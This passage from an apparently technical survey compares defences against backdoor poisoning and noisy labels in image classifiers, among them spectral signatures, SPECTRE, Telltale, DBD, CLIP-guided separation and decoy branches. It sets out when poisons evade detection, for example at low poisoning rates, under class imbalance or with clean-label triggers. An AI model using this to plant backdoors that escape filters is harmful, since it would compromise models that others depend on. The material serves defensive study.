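In Chen and colleagues' experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means almost always put the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones.

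The poisoned share of one class matters more here than ε, the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If an attacker relabels 500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes as "ship", ε is 1%, but the poisons make up 9% of the images with that label because there are only 5,000 real ships. When ε is 10%, there are as many poisons as real ships. Beyond that point, a rule that flags the smaller cluster removes the real ships and keeps the poisons. The retraining test doesn't depend on which cluster is larger, but it is poorly suited to clean-label poisons because those images belong to the class on their label.

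Clustering also fails when there are too few poisons. Suppose the clean features have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a share p of the class is poisons at distance d from the clean centre. Giving the poisons their own cluster reduces the average squared distance by p(1 − p)d². Splitting the clean examples in half reduces it by about 0.64(1 − p). So k-means isolates the poisons only if pd² is greater than roughly 0.64. Poisons that make up 9% of the class must be at least 2.7 standard deviations away, and poisons that make up 0.5%, as in the Narcissus test, must be more than 11 away. At smaller distances, k-means splits the clean examples and leaves the poisons mixed in with them.

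Subtle triggers can leave the features of clean and poisoned examples too close together to separate well. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a trigger that changes a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) applies the spectral filter's search for the direction of largest variance to a network's features.

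1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the features of every example.
2. For each label, calculate the mean m of the features and subtract it from each example's features f.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, ((f − m) · v)².
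5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisons, and retrain.

In the original experiments, this procedure removed many of the poisoned examples, and often all. The retrained networks misclassified images containing the trigger at almost the same rate as networks trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same procedure for models of program code.

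The method works only if the poisons cause more variance than any natural difference within the class. Suppose the features of real ships have a variance of 3 along one direction, which reflects whether the ship is at sea or in harbour, and 1 along all others. The poisons lie at a distance of 6 along one of the other directions. If they make up 9% of the class, they raise the variance there from 1 to 3.9, and the method finds them. If they make up 0.5%, the variance rises only to 1.2. The top direction is still the one for sea and harbour, so the method removes ships in unusual settings.

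When poisons are the majority, the filter removes clean examples first because they have higher scores. If a fraction p of the examples are poisons and the two groups are a distance d apart, clean examples lie pd from the combined mean and poisons lie (1 − p)d from it. With 60% poisons and d = 6, those distances are 3.6 and 2.4.

The filter also removes many clean images when the defender doesn't know the target class, because the defender must then apply it to every class. If the defender expects 500 poisons, the rule removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even if it catches every poison, it discards 7,000 clean images, a false-positive rate of 14%.

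### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to stop natural variation from hiding a small group of poisons. It first estimates the covariance of the clean features with robust statistics, so that a few poisons have little effect on the estimate. It then whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples should have a variance of 1 in every direction. Finally, it scores examples along directions where the variance is still too high.

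In the ship example, whitening reduces the sea-and-harbour variance from 3 to 1. The direction that contains the poisons still has a variance of 1.2, which is now the larger of the two. This works only if the covariance estimate is robust, because an ordinary estimate would include the poisons' contribution, and whitening would then reduce that direction to 1 as well.

Chance variation can still hide a small excess like this. With 5,000 clean images and 10 dimensions, random sampling alone raises the largest measured variance from 1 to about 1.09. With 500 dimensions, the largest variance rises to about 1.7, so a variance of 1.2 no longer looks unusual. If poisons are the majority, the robust estimate may describe them instead of the clean examples. Gao and colleagues also note that both SPECTRE and spectral signatures need the poisoning rate to decide how many examples to remove.

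*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, in which a small number of synthetic images replace a full training set. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images in a dataset of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%. This test is unusually hard because covariance is difficult to estimate from so few images.

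### How the filters compare

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 detection methods, not including SPECTRE, on ten attacks. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate. Without a defence, every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

BadNets adds a small patch to the image. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, and adaptive blend aims to prevent poisons from forming a separate group in feature space. Among the newer defences, STRIP and RPP both disturb an input and measure how the network's prediction responds, while TED follows how an input's features change from layer to layer. (The next section explains ASSET and confusion training.)

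| Defence | BadNets | WaNet | Adaptive blend | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 59.6% / 8.8% | 83.6% / 8.2% | 61.3% / 5.1% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 88.0% / 9.3% | 45.6% / 17.9% | 9.3% / 26.7% |
| ABL | 86.4% / 3.9% | 78.6% / 8.2% | 50.2% / 3.9% | 20.3% / 1.7% | 1.8% / 2.8% |
| STRIP | 98.5% / 10.3% | 13.3% / 29.9% | 87.6% / 20.5% | 22.6% / 16.1% | 0.0% / 0.8% |
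| Confusion training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 92.6% / 9.5% | 86.7% / 6.5% | 82.1% / 11.2% | 22.1% / 17.5% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 93.0% / 11.7% | 80.3% / 10.6% | 52.9% / 15.4% | 92.1% / 4.3% |
| TED | 100% / 2.9% | 92.6% / 8.8% | 86.2% / 13.5% | 90.3% / 11.4% | 91.7% / 10.5% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 93.7% / 6.5% | 89.0% / 10.4% | 95.0% / 16.2% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

All eight methods catch most BadNets poisons, so a good result on that attack is weak evidence that a method will work on other attacks. On Narcissus, spectral signatures do only slightly better than removing images at random. Activation clustering does worse than random, since it removes clean images at almost three times the rate of poisons. ABL misses nearly all of the Narcissus poisons, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that these poisons have unusually high losses. The table is somewhat unfair to ABL, though, because it was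 designed to unlearn a backdoor from a few poisons and doesn't need high recall.

The methods that catch Narcissus also remove many clean images. If 25 of the 50,000 images were poisons, RPP would catch 24 of them at its rates and discard about 9,800 clean images, giving a precision of about 0.2%.

Lin and colleagues then made one class larger than the other nine. The attacker took images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large one. This table shows recall on BadNets:

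| Size of the largest class relative to the others | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | TED | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.1% | 97.8% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 2 times | 55.6% | 56.1% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| 10 times | 35.2% | 50.8% | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% |

This is partly because the same ε becomes a smaller share of the target class. Suppose poisons make up 0.3% of the dataset. With equal classes, the target class has 150 poisons and 5,000 clean images, so poisons are 2.9% of it. If the target class still has 5,000 clean images but each other class has only 25, the dataset is much smaller, and 0.3% of it is about 16 poisons. These make up 0.3% of the target class, too few to form a cluster or dominate the variance unless they are very far from the clean examples.

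### Poisons that are not outliers

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, the idea that planted examples form a distinct group in the network's features. Tran, Li and Madry gave some reasons to expect that training would naturally produce such a group, and saw this as a barrier to undetectable attacks. The main criticism of these defences is that planted examples need not form a distinct group. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that they need not be outliers, and Qi and colleagues made the same point about neural network features.

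*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an early failure of spectral signatures. The researchers planted 100 poisons in a class with 800 clean images and ran the defence on that class, already knowing it was poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images per test. In most tests it caught no poisons, and in the best one it caught almost half of them. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The poisons must therefore have been closer to the mean than many clean images, at least along the direction the method used. Lowering the threshold would have removed more clean images before it reached most of the poisons.

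The evidence on Qi and colleagues' attacks is less consistent. Gao and colleagues say the adaptive blend attack evaded spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE. But in Lin and colleagues' tests with classes of equal size, spectral signatures caught 84% of the attack's poisoned examples and activation clustering caught 88%.

The number of poisons may account for the difference. When Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues required a success rate above 90%, which may have taken more poisons and made them easier to find. Detection was also fragile in their tests. When the largest class was only twice the size of the others, recall on adaptive blend fell to 16% for spectral signatures and 21% for activation clustering.

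A dataset may still contain poisoned examples even if a feature filter finds no separate group. The defender then needs other evidence, such as how the network's fit to each example changes during training.

### Loss curves over a whole training run

Gao and colleagues' own method, Telltale, uses each example's loss over many epochs and doesn't assume that poisons have higher or lower losses than clean examples.

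1. Record the loss on every example at every epoch, and discard the epochs before the validation loss levels off. In a 120-epoch BadNets test, this left the last 28 or so.
2. Compress each loss curve with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter summary.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the result as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Two examples with the same average loss can differ in how quickly and regularly their losses fluctuate.
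4. Group the transformed curves with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points with enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as outliers.

DBSCAN can return a single cluster, so it doesn't have to divide clean data in two. When Gao and colleagues used k-means with two clusters instead, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset as poisoned. Telltale flagged 1.2% of clean CIFAR-10.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Share of the dataset poisoned | Recall | False-positive rate |
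|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| WaNet | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% |

At these rates, filtering removes 24 of the 25 Narcissus poisons along with about 300 clean images. Only 7% of the removed images are poisons, but losing 300 clean images is far less harmful than losing thousands. Many of the poisons that Telltale missed may have been harmless. The network had failed to learn the attacker's label for 40 of the 67 missed WaNet poisons.

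Unlike filters that compare examples with the same label, Telltale can also work on data that isn't divided into classes. In a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, it caught all the poisoned examples with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

Each step seems to improve detection. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons, leaving out the Fourier transform cut recall to 83% and raised the false-positive rate to 40%. Using the full loss curves instead of the later epochs reduced recall on Narcissus to 84%.

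These results are strong, but they come from the team that designed the method. The adaptive attack in their tests was designed to hide poisons in a network's features, not its loss curves. An attacker who knew about Telltale would target the loss curves instead, and these experiments don't show how well Telltale would work against that attack.

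## Can training be arranged so that suspect examples separate from clean ones?

Most of the filters described so far train a network normally, then look for a difference in losses or features between clean and contaminated examples. They fail if the difference is too small or an attacker has hidden it. Other methods change the training so that the two groups separate. Anti-Backdoor Learning already did some of this by holding the losses of clean examples near a threshold while those of poisoned examples fell.

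Creating a gap between suspect and clean examples requires something that ordinary training on untrusted labels lacks, which can be a way of learning without labels, a few trusted examples, an outside model, or an extra branch in the network.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers, so that related images get similar lists. The label-free version makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by random cropping, recolouring and so on. The loss for view i, whose partner from the same image is view j, is

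ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/κ) / Σ exp(s(i, b)/κ) ],

where the sum runs over every view b in the batch except i itself. The similarity s is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature κ controls how much the closest views dominate the sum, with lower values making them dominate more.

Take a batch of three images: a dog, a horse and a truck. One view of the dog has a similarity of 0.9 to the other view of the dog, 0.5 to each view of the horse and 0.1 to each view of the truck. If κ is 0.5, the exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, and the loss is

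−log [ 6.05 / (6.05 + 2 × 2.72 + 2 × 1.22) ] = −log 0.434 = 0.83.

Training lowers this loss by moving the dog's two views closer together and the other views farther from them. If the similarity to the horse fell to 0.1, the loss would be 0.59.

The formula contains no labels, so wrong labels can't affect the features learned this way. The features depend on what the two views of an image have in common. For example, the shape of a snout usually survives cropping and recolouring, so it helps in matching the two views.

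A trigger can survive too. Cropping often cuts a small corner patch out of one view, which makes the patch a poor clue for matching the two views. But if an attacker blends a faint second picture over the whole image, that picture appears in both views and in few other images, so the encoder may place images with this trigger close together, whatever their labels.

Supervised contrastive learning treats all images with the same label as partners. If someone labels the horse "dog", each view of the horse becomes a partner for the dog view, with a loss of 1.63. Training lowers that loss by pulling the horse towards the dog. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) reports that supervised contrastive learning clearly outperforms the label-free version on clean datasets but is vulnerable to label noise.

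Li, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Selective-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured how much label noise degrades supervised contrastive features on CIFAR-100 by classifying test images according to their nearest neighbours in feature space. Accuracy was 72.7% with correct labels, 58.3% at 20% symmetric noise and 41.0% at 80%. Features learned without labels reached 56.2%, so at 80% noise it was better to ignore the labels.

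The drop is so large because a pair is reliable only if its two labels are consistent. XMix's formula for neighbouring images also gives the chance that two images with the same label truly share a class. With 100 classes, that chance is 64% at 20% noise and 5% at 80% noise.

### UNICON

*UNICON* (Karim, Rizve and colleagues, 2022) adds label-free contrastive learning to a filter much like DivideMix. It scores each example by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the given label and the average prediction of two networks. The score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.05 when the networks give the label an average probability of 90%, 0.31 at 50% and 0.85 at 5%.

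When an example has a single given label, the score depends only on the probability the model assigns to that label, so it ranks examples in the same order as the ordinary loss. Its advantage is a fixed scale, which lets UNICON set a cut-off without fitting curves to the losses. UNICON's other differences from DivideMix come after the scoring.

1. Set the cut-off at the average score, or somewhat lower if the average is high. Count the share of examples below it.
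2. Select that share of the dataset, taking the same number of examples from each class. If the share is 20% on CIFAR-10, UNICON takes the 1,000 lowest-scoring images from each class.
3. Keep the labels of the selected images, drop the others, and train by semi-supervised learning.
4. Apply the contrastive loss to the images that lost their labels.

Like ProMix, UNICON selects the same number of examples from each class so that the easy classes don't dominate. On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, DivideMix's first selection after the warm-up contained 1,228 images from one class and 10 from another. UNICON's contrastive loss improves the features without using the given or guessed labels, so errors in either have less influence on the next selection.

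Karim and colleagues removed each part in turn. The table gives test accuracy under symmetric noise, with DivideMix for comparison.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | CIFAR-100, 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UNICON | 95.6% | 90.8% | 44.8% |
| Scores from one network | 95.2% | 88.8% | 42.4% |
| No contrastive loss | 94.9% | 87.3% | 41.8% |
| No class balancing | 94.3% | 85.5% | 39.9% |
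| DivideMix | 94.6% | 76.0% | 31.5% |

Contrastive learning adds 3.5 points to UNICON's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise and less than one point at 50%. Class balancing adds more in every setting tested. UNICON's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 87.6% at 92% noise, 80.8% at 95% and 50.6% at 98%.

The paper describes symmetric noise as changing labels only to other classes, but at 90% noise that would leave no usable signal. The experiments must have redrawn labels from all ten classes, as the DivideMix experiments did.

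UNICON relies on the true classes being about equal in size. If one class is rare, selecting equally from every class takes too large a share of the examples labelled as that class, including mislabelled ones. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that other methods may do better when there is little noise.

Results on real label errors are much weaker. On Clothing1M, UNICON beat DivideMix by only 0.2 points. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) tested seven methods on Animal-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals in which about 8% of the labels are wrong. UNICON came last with 71.1%, while DivideMix reached 81.5%. Yet UNICON was the best of the methods the paper compared on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise. The Animal-10N comparison doesn't include ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether UNICON was worse than no defence.

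Sun and colleagues use the same divergence to compare a network's predictions for two views of one image, and treat a large difference as a sign that the image shows none of the classes. Such an image needs different treatment from a mislabelled image of a dog, because no available label is right for it.

### Choosing reliable pairs

Li, Xia and colleagues keep the supervised form of contrastive learning but use only pairs that look reliable. Their method, Sel-CL, exploits the fact that two images can form a correct pair even if both have the wrong label. For example, two cat images both labelled "dog" should still be placed close together.

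1. Train briefly without labels to get usable features.
2. Find each image's 250 nearest neighbours and give the image their most common label as a provisional one.
3. Compare each image's given label with the provisional labels around it. Select those that agree best, with about the same number from each class.
4. Pair up selected images that have the same given label.
5. Add any other pair of images with the same given label if they are similar enough. The threshold comes from the similarities of the pairs in step 4.
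6. Train on these pairs with the supervised contrastive loss, and on the remaining images without labels. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at every epoch.

On CIFAR-100, Sel-CL's features scored 75.4% at 20% symmetric noise and 62.5% at 80%, compared with 58.3% and 41.0% for the plain supervised version. Sel-CL also blends images and trains a classifier alongside the encoder, and it was five points ahead even with correct labels, so some of this advantage is unrelated to noise.

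A test at 40% asymmetric noise isolates the effect of choosing pairs:

| Examples and pairs used, CIFAR-100 | Score of the features |
|---|---|
| All examples and all same-label pairs | 68.7% |
| Selected examples and pairs among them | 70.3% |
| The same, plus similar pairs from step 5 | 72.7% |
| Only correctly labelled examples and pairs among them | 71.5% |
| Correctly labelled examples and every truly matching pair | 76.6% |

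Sel-CL's imperfect selection did better than a perfect filter that kept only correctly labelled examples. The perfect filter would discard two cats both labelled "dog", for example, and lose the useful information that they belong to the same class. Asymmetric noise produces many such pairs because most mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

Sel-CL's accuracy depends heavily on how it alters the images. After fine-tuning, it reached 81.9% on CIFAR-10 at 90% symmetric noise. When Li, Xia and colleagues switched to AugMix, another standard set of alterations, accuracy fell to 67.5%. If the alterations teach the encoder the wrong kind of similarity, the neighbours in step 2 come from different classes and their labels provide little evidence. At 90% noise on CIFAR-100, only 62% of the examples Sel-CL selected had the right label.

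Mao, Peng and Gu choose pairs by the network's own predicted labels instead. They use 1,000 clean images to judge whether the predictions seem useful, and give a pair more weight if both do. This raised the estimated share of correct pairs from about 85% to over 95%. At 90% noise, however, the method gave nearly every example the minimum weight, and training stagnated.

### Decoupled training against backdoors

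Decoupled training, or DBD, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses label-free features to find poisons.

1. Train an encoder on the images alone.
2. Fit a classifier to its features using the untrusted labels, and record the loss on each example.
3. Keep the labels with low losses, drop the rest, and tune the whole network by semi-supervised learning.

Suppose an attacker adds a small patch to a picture of a truck and labels it "aeroplane". The encoder has probably placed the picture among other trucks, so the label fits badly. The loss is therefore high, whereas in ordinary training it would be low, and the small-loss criterion works again.

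Poisoned examples no longer separate from clean ones if the encoder has learned to recognise the trigger, because the classifier can then link the trigger to the attacker's label. Clean-label poisons create no conflict between image and label, since their images belong to the labelled class.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) report different results from testing DBD on some of the same attacks. The table gives attack success after DBD, in all cases on 18-layer networks. The poisoning rate was usually 5% in Xu's tests and 10% in Zhu's, but it differed for some clean-label attacks. The Blend attack overlays a second picture, and SIG is a clean-label attack.

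| Attack | CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 2.6% | 0.1% | 96.1% |
| Blend | 100% | 3.8% | 99.7% |
| SIG | 97.5% | 1.6% | 75.6% |

DBD stops BadNets every time, which fits the idea that cropping makes a small patch hard to learn without labels. The other results vary too much for the type of trigger alone to explain them. CIFAR-100 may be harder for DBD because its classes are harder to separate without labels. Clean examples would then have higher losses, so more poisons would fall below the threshold.

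DBD is also slow. Xu and colleagues needed about 27,000 seconds to run it on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 1,000 for ordinary training. It can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. With a smaller network on clean CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured 70.1% accuracy after DBD and 91.2% after ordinary training. They attribute the loss to the clean examples that DBD treats as poisoned. That can't be the whole explanation, because DBD reached 87% with the same network when the data contained BadNets poisons.

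### Opposing objectives and random labels

A small trusted set lets the defender treat clean patterns and triggers differently during training. ASSET does this by training a network to lower a loss on the trusted examples and raise the same loss on the suspect dataset.

Most cat images in the suspect dataset look like trusted cat images, so the two objectives largely cancel out for them. A trigger appears only in the suspect data, so nothing offsets the increase in loss on the poisons. The defender then flags the examples with the highest losses.

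Confusion training uses the trusted set in almost the opposite way, giving its images random labels and mixing them into the training data. This makes it hard for the network to learn that wings mean "aeroplane", because trusted aeroplanes are now labelled "frog" or "ship". But no trusted image contains the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the attacker's label remains easy to learn. The defender flags the examples whose labels the resulting network still predicts.

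The ratio of randomly labelled trusted data to suspect data matters. Suppose that, among ten classes, the network sees nine randomly labelled trusted aeroplanes for every correctly labelled suspect one. About 19% of these pictures are then labelled "aeroplane" and 9% carry each of the other labels, the same proportions as under 90% symmetric noise. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 still reached 42.7% accuracy at that noise rate, so the confusion is far from complete. A trigger always appears with the same label, so the random labels don't compete with it.

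In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, confusion training did much worse than ASSET on Narcissus, although both methods did well on BadNets and WaNet. This may be because the Narcissus trigger resembles the target class's own features so closely that the random labels disrupt the trigger as well as those features.

ASSET performed poorly against the Sleeper Agent attack, missing almost half of the poisons. The gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples narrows if the poisons resemble trusted examples. ASSET can also flag clean but unusual images that have no counterpart in the trusted set, because nothing opposes the rise in their loss either.

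Both methods fail if poisoned examples enter the trusted set. ASSET would then lower the loss on examples with the trigger as well, and confusion training would give those examples random labels.

### CLIP-guided separation

A defender without trusted examples can use a model that someone else trained on different data, such as CLIP, which was trained by contrastive learning on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on the defender's dataset. Xu and colleagues' defence, CGD, uses CLIP to check labels.

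CGD gives each example two scores. The first is CLIP's loss on the given label, which is high if the label doesn't match the picture. The second is the loss of a model trained on the untrusted data for five epochs, which tends to be very low if the example contains a trigger the model has already learned.

A truck with a patch and the label "aeroplane" should have a high CLIP loss. A clean-label poison should have a low CLIP loss, because its label is right, but may stand out through an unusually low loss in the suspicious model. CGD ranks the dataset by each score and splits it as follows:

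- **Suspect:** the 10% with the highest CLIP losses, and the 10% with the lowest losses in the suspicious model.
- **Clean:** everything outside the highest 20% of CLIP losses and the lowest 20% of the suspicious model's losses.
- **Mixed:** the remaining examples, which CGD doesn't use.

It then fine-tunes the fully trained suspicious model to lower the loss on the clean subset, raise the loss on the suspect examples' given labels, and move the predictions for those examples towards CLIP's. The last objective gives the model something to learn in place of the attacker's label. The average attack success rate was 0.1% with all three objectives and 53.5% without the last one.

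In the main tests, covering 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, CGD cut average attack success from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The defence took less than three minutes after ordinary training. In tests at other poisoning rates, it cut average attack success to 1.0% at a poisoning rate of 1% and to 0.2% at 10%.

The two scores detect different attacks. Using CLIP's score alone still let clean-label attacks succeed 46% of the time. Using the suspicious model's score alone lowered that rate to 1%, but let attacks such as WaNet, whose triggers are subtle or vary between images, succeed 58% of the time.

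CGD's cut-offs don't depend on ε. The suspect set always contains between 10% and 20% of the data, so at 1% contamination at least 90% of that set is clean. This does little harm, probably because CGD gives very small weights to the two objectives for suspect examples. High contamination is a bigger problem. The clean subset excludes at most 40% of the data, so if half the examples are poisoned, at least a sixth of the "clean" subset must be poisoned.

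The CLIP score is useless when CLIP can't do the task. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, still succeeded every time. Replacing CLIP with a version that was 38.8% accurate cut BPP's success rate to 2.6%. On tissue images with two classes, the attack success rate was 69.5% with CLIP, which was 52.3% accurate, and 6.1% with a medical version of CLIP, which was 62.7% accurate.

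CGD's success depends on how far CLIP's accuracy exceeds chance. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 7.5%, and CGD still kept attack success at 5% or less. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, and 7.5% is 15 times that.

Xu and colleagues didn't include Narcissus, which would be a harder test. Its poisons are correctly labelled, so CLIP's loss on them should be low. Gao and colleagues found that these poisons have higher losses than clean images throughout training, so the suspicious model's score would probably miss them too. The clean-label attacks that Xu and colleagues tested used many more poisons, usually half of the target class, and those poisons had low losses.

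### The decoy branch

Zhu and colleagues published a defence in August 2026 that needs no trusted examples or outside model. They add a small decoy branch alongside the main network, running from the input straight to the final classifier, so that the trigger is easier to learn there than in the main network. After training, they discard the decoy, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

The decoy for a small network on CIFAR-10 has only two convolutional blocks, each with an attention step that emphasises certain parts of the image. It is too simple to learn much about animals and vehicles, but it can quickly link a trigger to a label. In the first few epochs, the decoy had higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the main branch.

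Left alone, the main branch would eventually learn the backdoor too. After a one-epoch warm-up, the method therefore drives the branches apart.

1. Combine the two predictions, giving more weight to the less certain branch. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class. If the main branch has an entropy of 0.6 and the decoy 0.2, the main branch gets 75% of the weight.
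2. Train the combined prediction to match the given label.
3. Penalise the branches for having similar features or making similar predictions.
4. Push each branch's features away from the other's average features for that class in the previous epoch, and hold the decoy close to its own.

The weights in step 1 let the main branch recover easy clean images that the decoy learned first. For poisoned images, the disagreement in step 3 eventually outweighs this effect. In one example, the decoy gave a poisoned image the attacker's label with near certainty. The main branch was even more certain of another class, so the decoy received almost all the weight. The combined prediction therefore matched the attacker's label, and training did not push the main branch to learn that label.

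The main branch's answer for that image was also wrong. The attack success rate counts only images classified as the attacker's chosen class, so a rate of zero doesn't mean the network correctly classifies images containing the trigger. Accuracy on those images would be a useful additional measure.

With the defence, ten attacks on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.4% of the time on average. Clean accuracy averaged 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without a defence. With a smaller network, the defence took 27% longer than ordinary training. On clean data, that network's accuracy was 90.4%, less than a percentage point below its accuracy with ordinary training.

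Zhu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. For clean-label attacks, these rates are shares of the target class. The researchers skipped the 1% test for two attacks that were too weak at low rates. Attack success stayed near zero in most cases, even at 50%. More poisons help the decoy learn the trigger quickly, and the method doesn't require choosing how many examples to remove.

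Clean accuracy fell at both ends of the range:

- **At 1%,** accuracy was lower for BadNets and Blend. With few poisons, the trigger is harder to distinguish from easy clean patterns, so the decoy keeps some of those patterns too.
- **Above 30% for WaNet and 40% for Dynamic,** accuracy dropped again. Dynamic uses a different trigger for each image. Both attacks also add triggers to further images without changing their labels, amounting to 20% of the dataset for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. At a 50% poisoning rate, only 30% or 40% of the images remain untouched.

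The size of the decoy can matter a great deal. This table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network:

| Decoy | BadNets | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.0% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two blocks, no attention | 0.0% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 0.0% | 80.4% | 65.2% |

A decoy that is too weak fails to learn the complicated triggers, but if it is too strong, its confidence rises too quickly and step 1 sends the poisoned examples to the main branch. Zhu and colleagues match the number of blocks to the main network's structure, a rule that worked across several networks. They also suggest adjusting the decoy for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success and therefore can't tell when the size is wrong.

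Three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded at most 1.9% of the time. Each attacker had tuned the triggers on a separate model, and their effect didn't carry over well to the new model the defender trained. The decoy also blocked Narcissus, but that test used at least several hundred poisons. An attack with 25 poisons would give the decoy far less to learn from, and clean accuracy had already begun to fall at 1%.

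## How much does a small set of trusted examples help?

ASSET and confusion training both rely on a few examples known to be clean. Someone has to check each one by hand, so it matters how many a defence needs and what happens when the checker misses a contaminated one.

Papers on noisy labels use the word "anchor" in two ways. An anchor point is an input that belongs to one class with near certainty, such as a sharp photograph of a dog. Nobody has verified its label, but the labels on such inputs show how often that class gets mislabelled. Some papers call trusted examples anchors, because a training method can use their verified labels to assess the rest of the data.

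### Anchor points and label-flip probabilities

Suppose that class 1 keeps its label 80% of the time, and that annotators label 30% of class 2 as class 1. If a picture has a probability p of belonging to class 1, the chance that it carries the label "class 1" is

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A network trained on the noisy labels learns to predict this chance. If it predicts 65% for a picture, the true probability is (0.65 − 0.3)/0.5 = 70%.

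This correction requires T, the table of flip probabilities, which can be obtained from anchor points. At an anchor point for class 1, p is 1, so the network should predict 80%, which is T(1, 1). At an anchor point for class 2, it should predict 30%, which is T(2, 1). One anchor point per class is enough to fill in the whole table.

The correction also multiplies errors. If the network predicts 67% instead of 65%, the corrected answer is 74% instead of 70%, which doubles the error. If both classes are mislabelled 45% of the time, the formula becomes 0.45 + 0.1p, and the same 2-point error changes the corrected answer from 70% to 90%. In general, the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b), where a and b are the two flip rates. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a tenfold increase in error takes 100 times as much data.

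Without verified labels, the defender must also guess which inputs are anchor points. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes the usual method, which takes the input with the highest predicted probability for each label. This can go wrong in two ways:

- **The input isn't a true anchor point.** If the chosen picture has only a 90% chance of being class 1, a perfect network predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%, and the table understates how often class 1 keeps its label. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) shows that such mistakes distort the table and make the final classifier less accurate.
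- **The network is overconfident.** A network that has memorised a picture's label may predict 99%, which makes the labels look almost free of noise. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) found that overconfidence is much worse when a network learns to predict noisy labels than when it learns to predict clean ones.

*Dual T* (2020) notes that nobody can identify the table from noisy labels without some knowledge of the clean ones, so more noisy data alone isn't enough. If 65% of a group of similar pictures are labelled "class 1", the flip rates above could be the cause, or the labels could all be correct and the group could really be 65% class 1.

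### Why a perfect table is not enough

The usual way to apply T, called forward correction, avoids the division. It converts the network's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the label, then computes the loss. In the example, a prediction of 70% becomes 65%, and if the picture's label is "class 1", the loss is −log 0.65 = 0.43. With enough data, minimising this loss gives the same classifier as training on clean labels.

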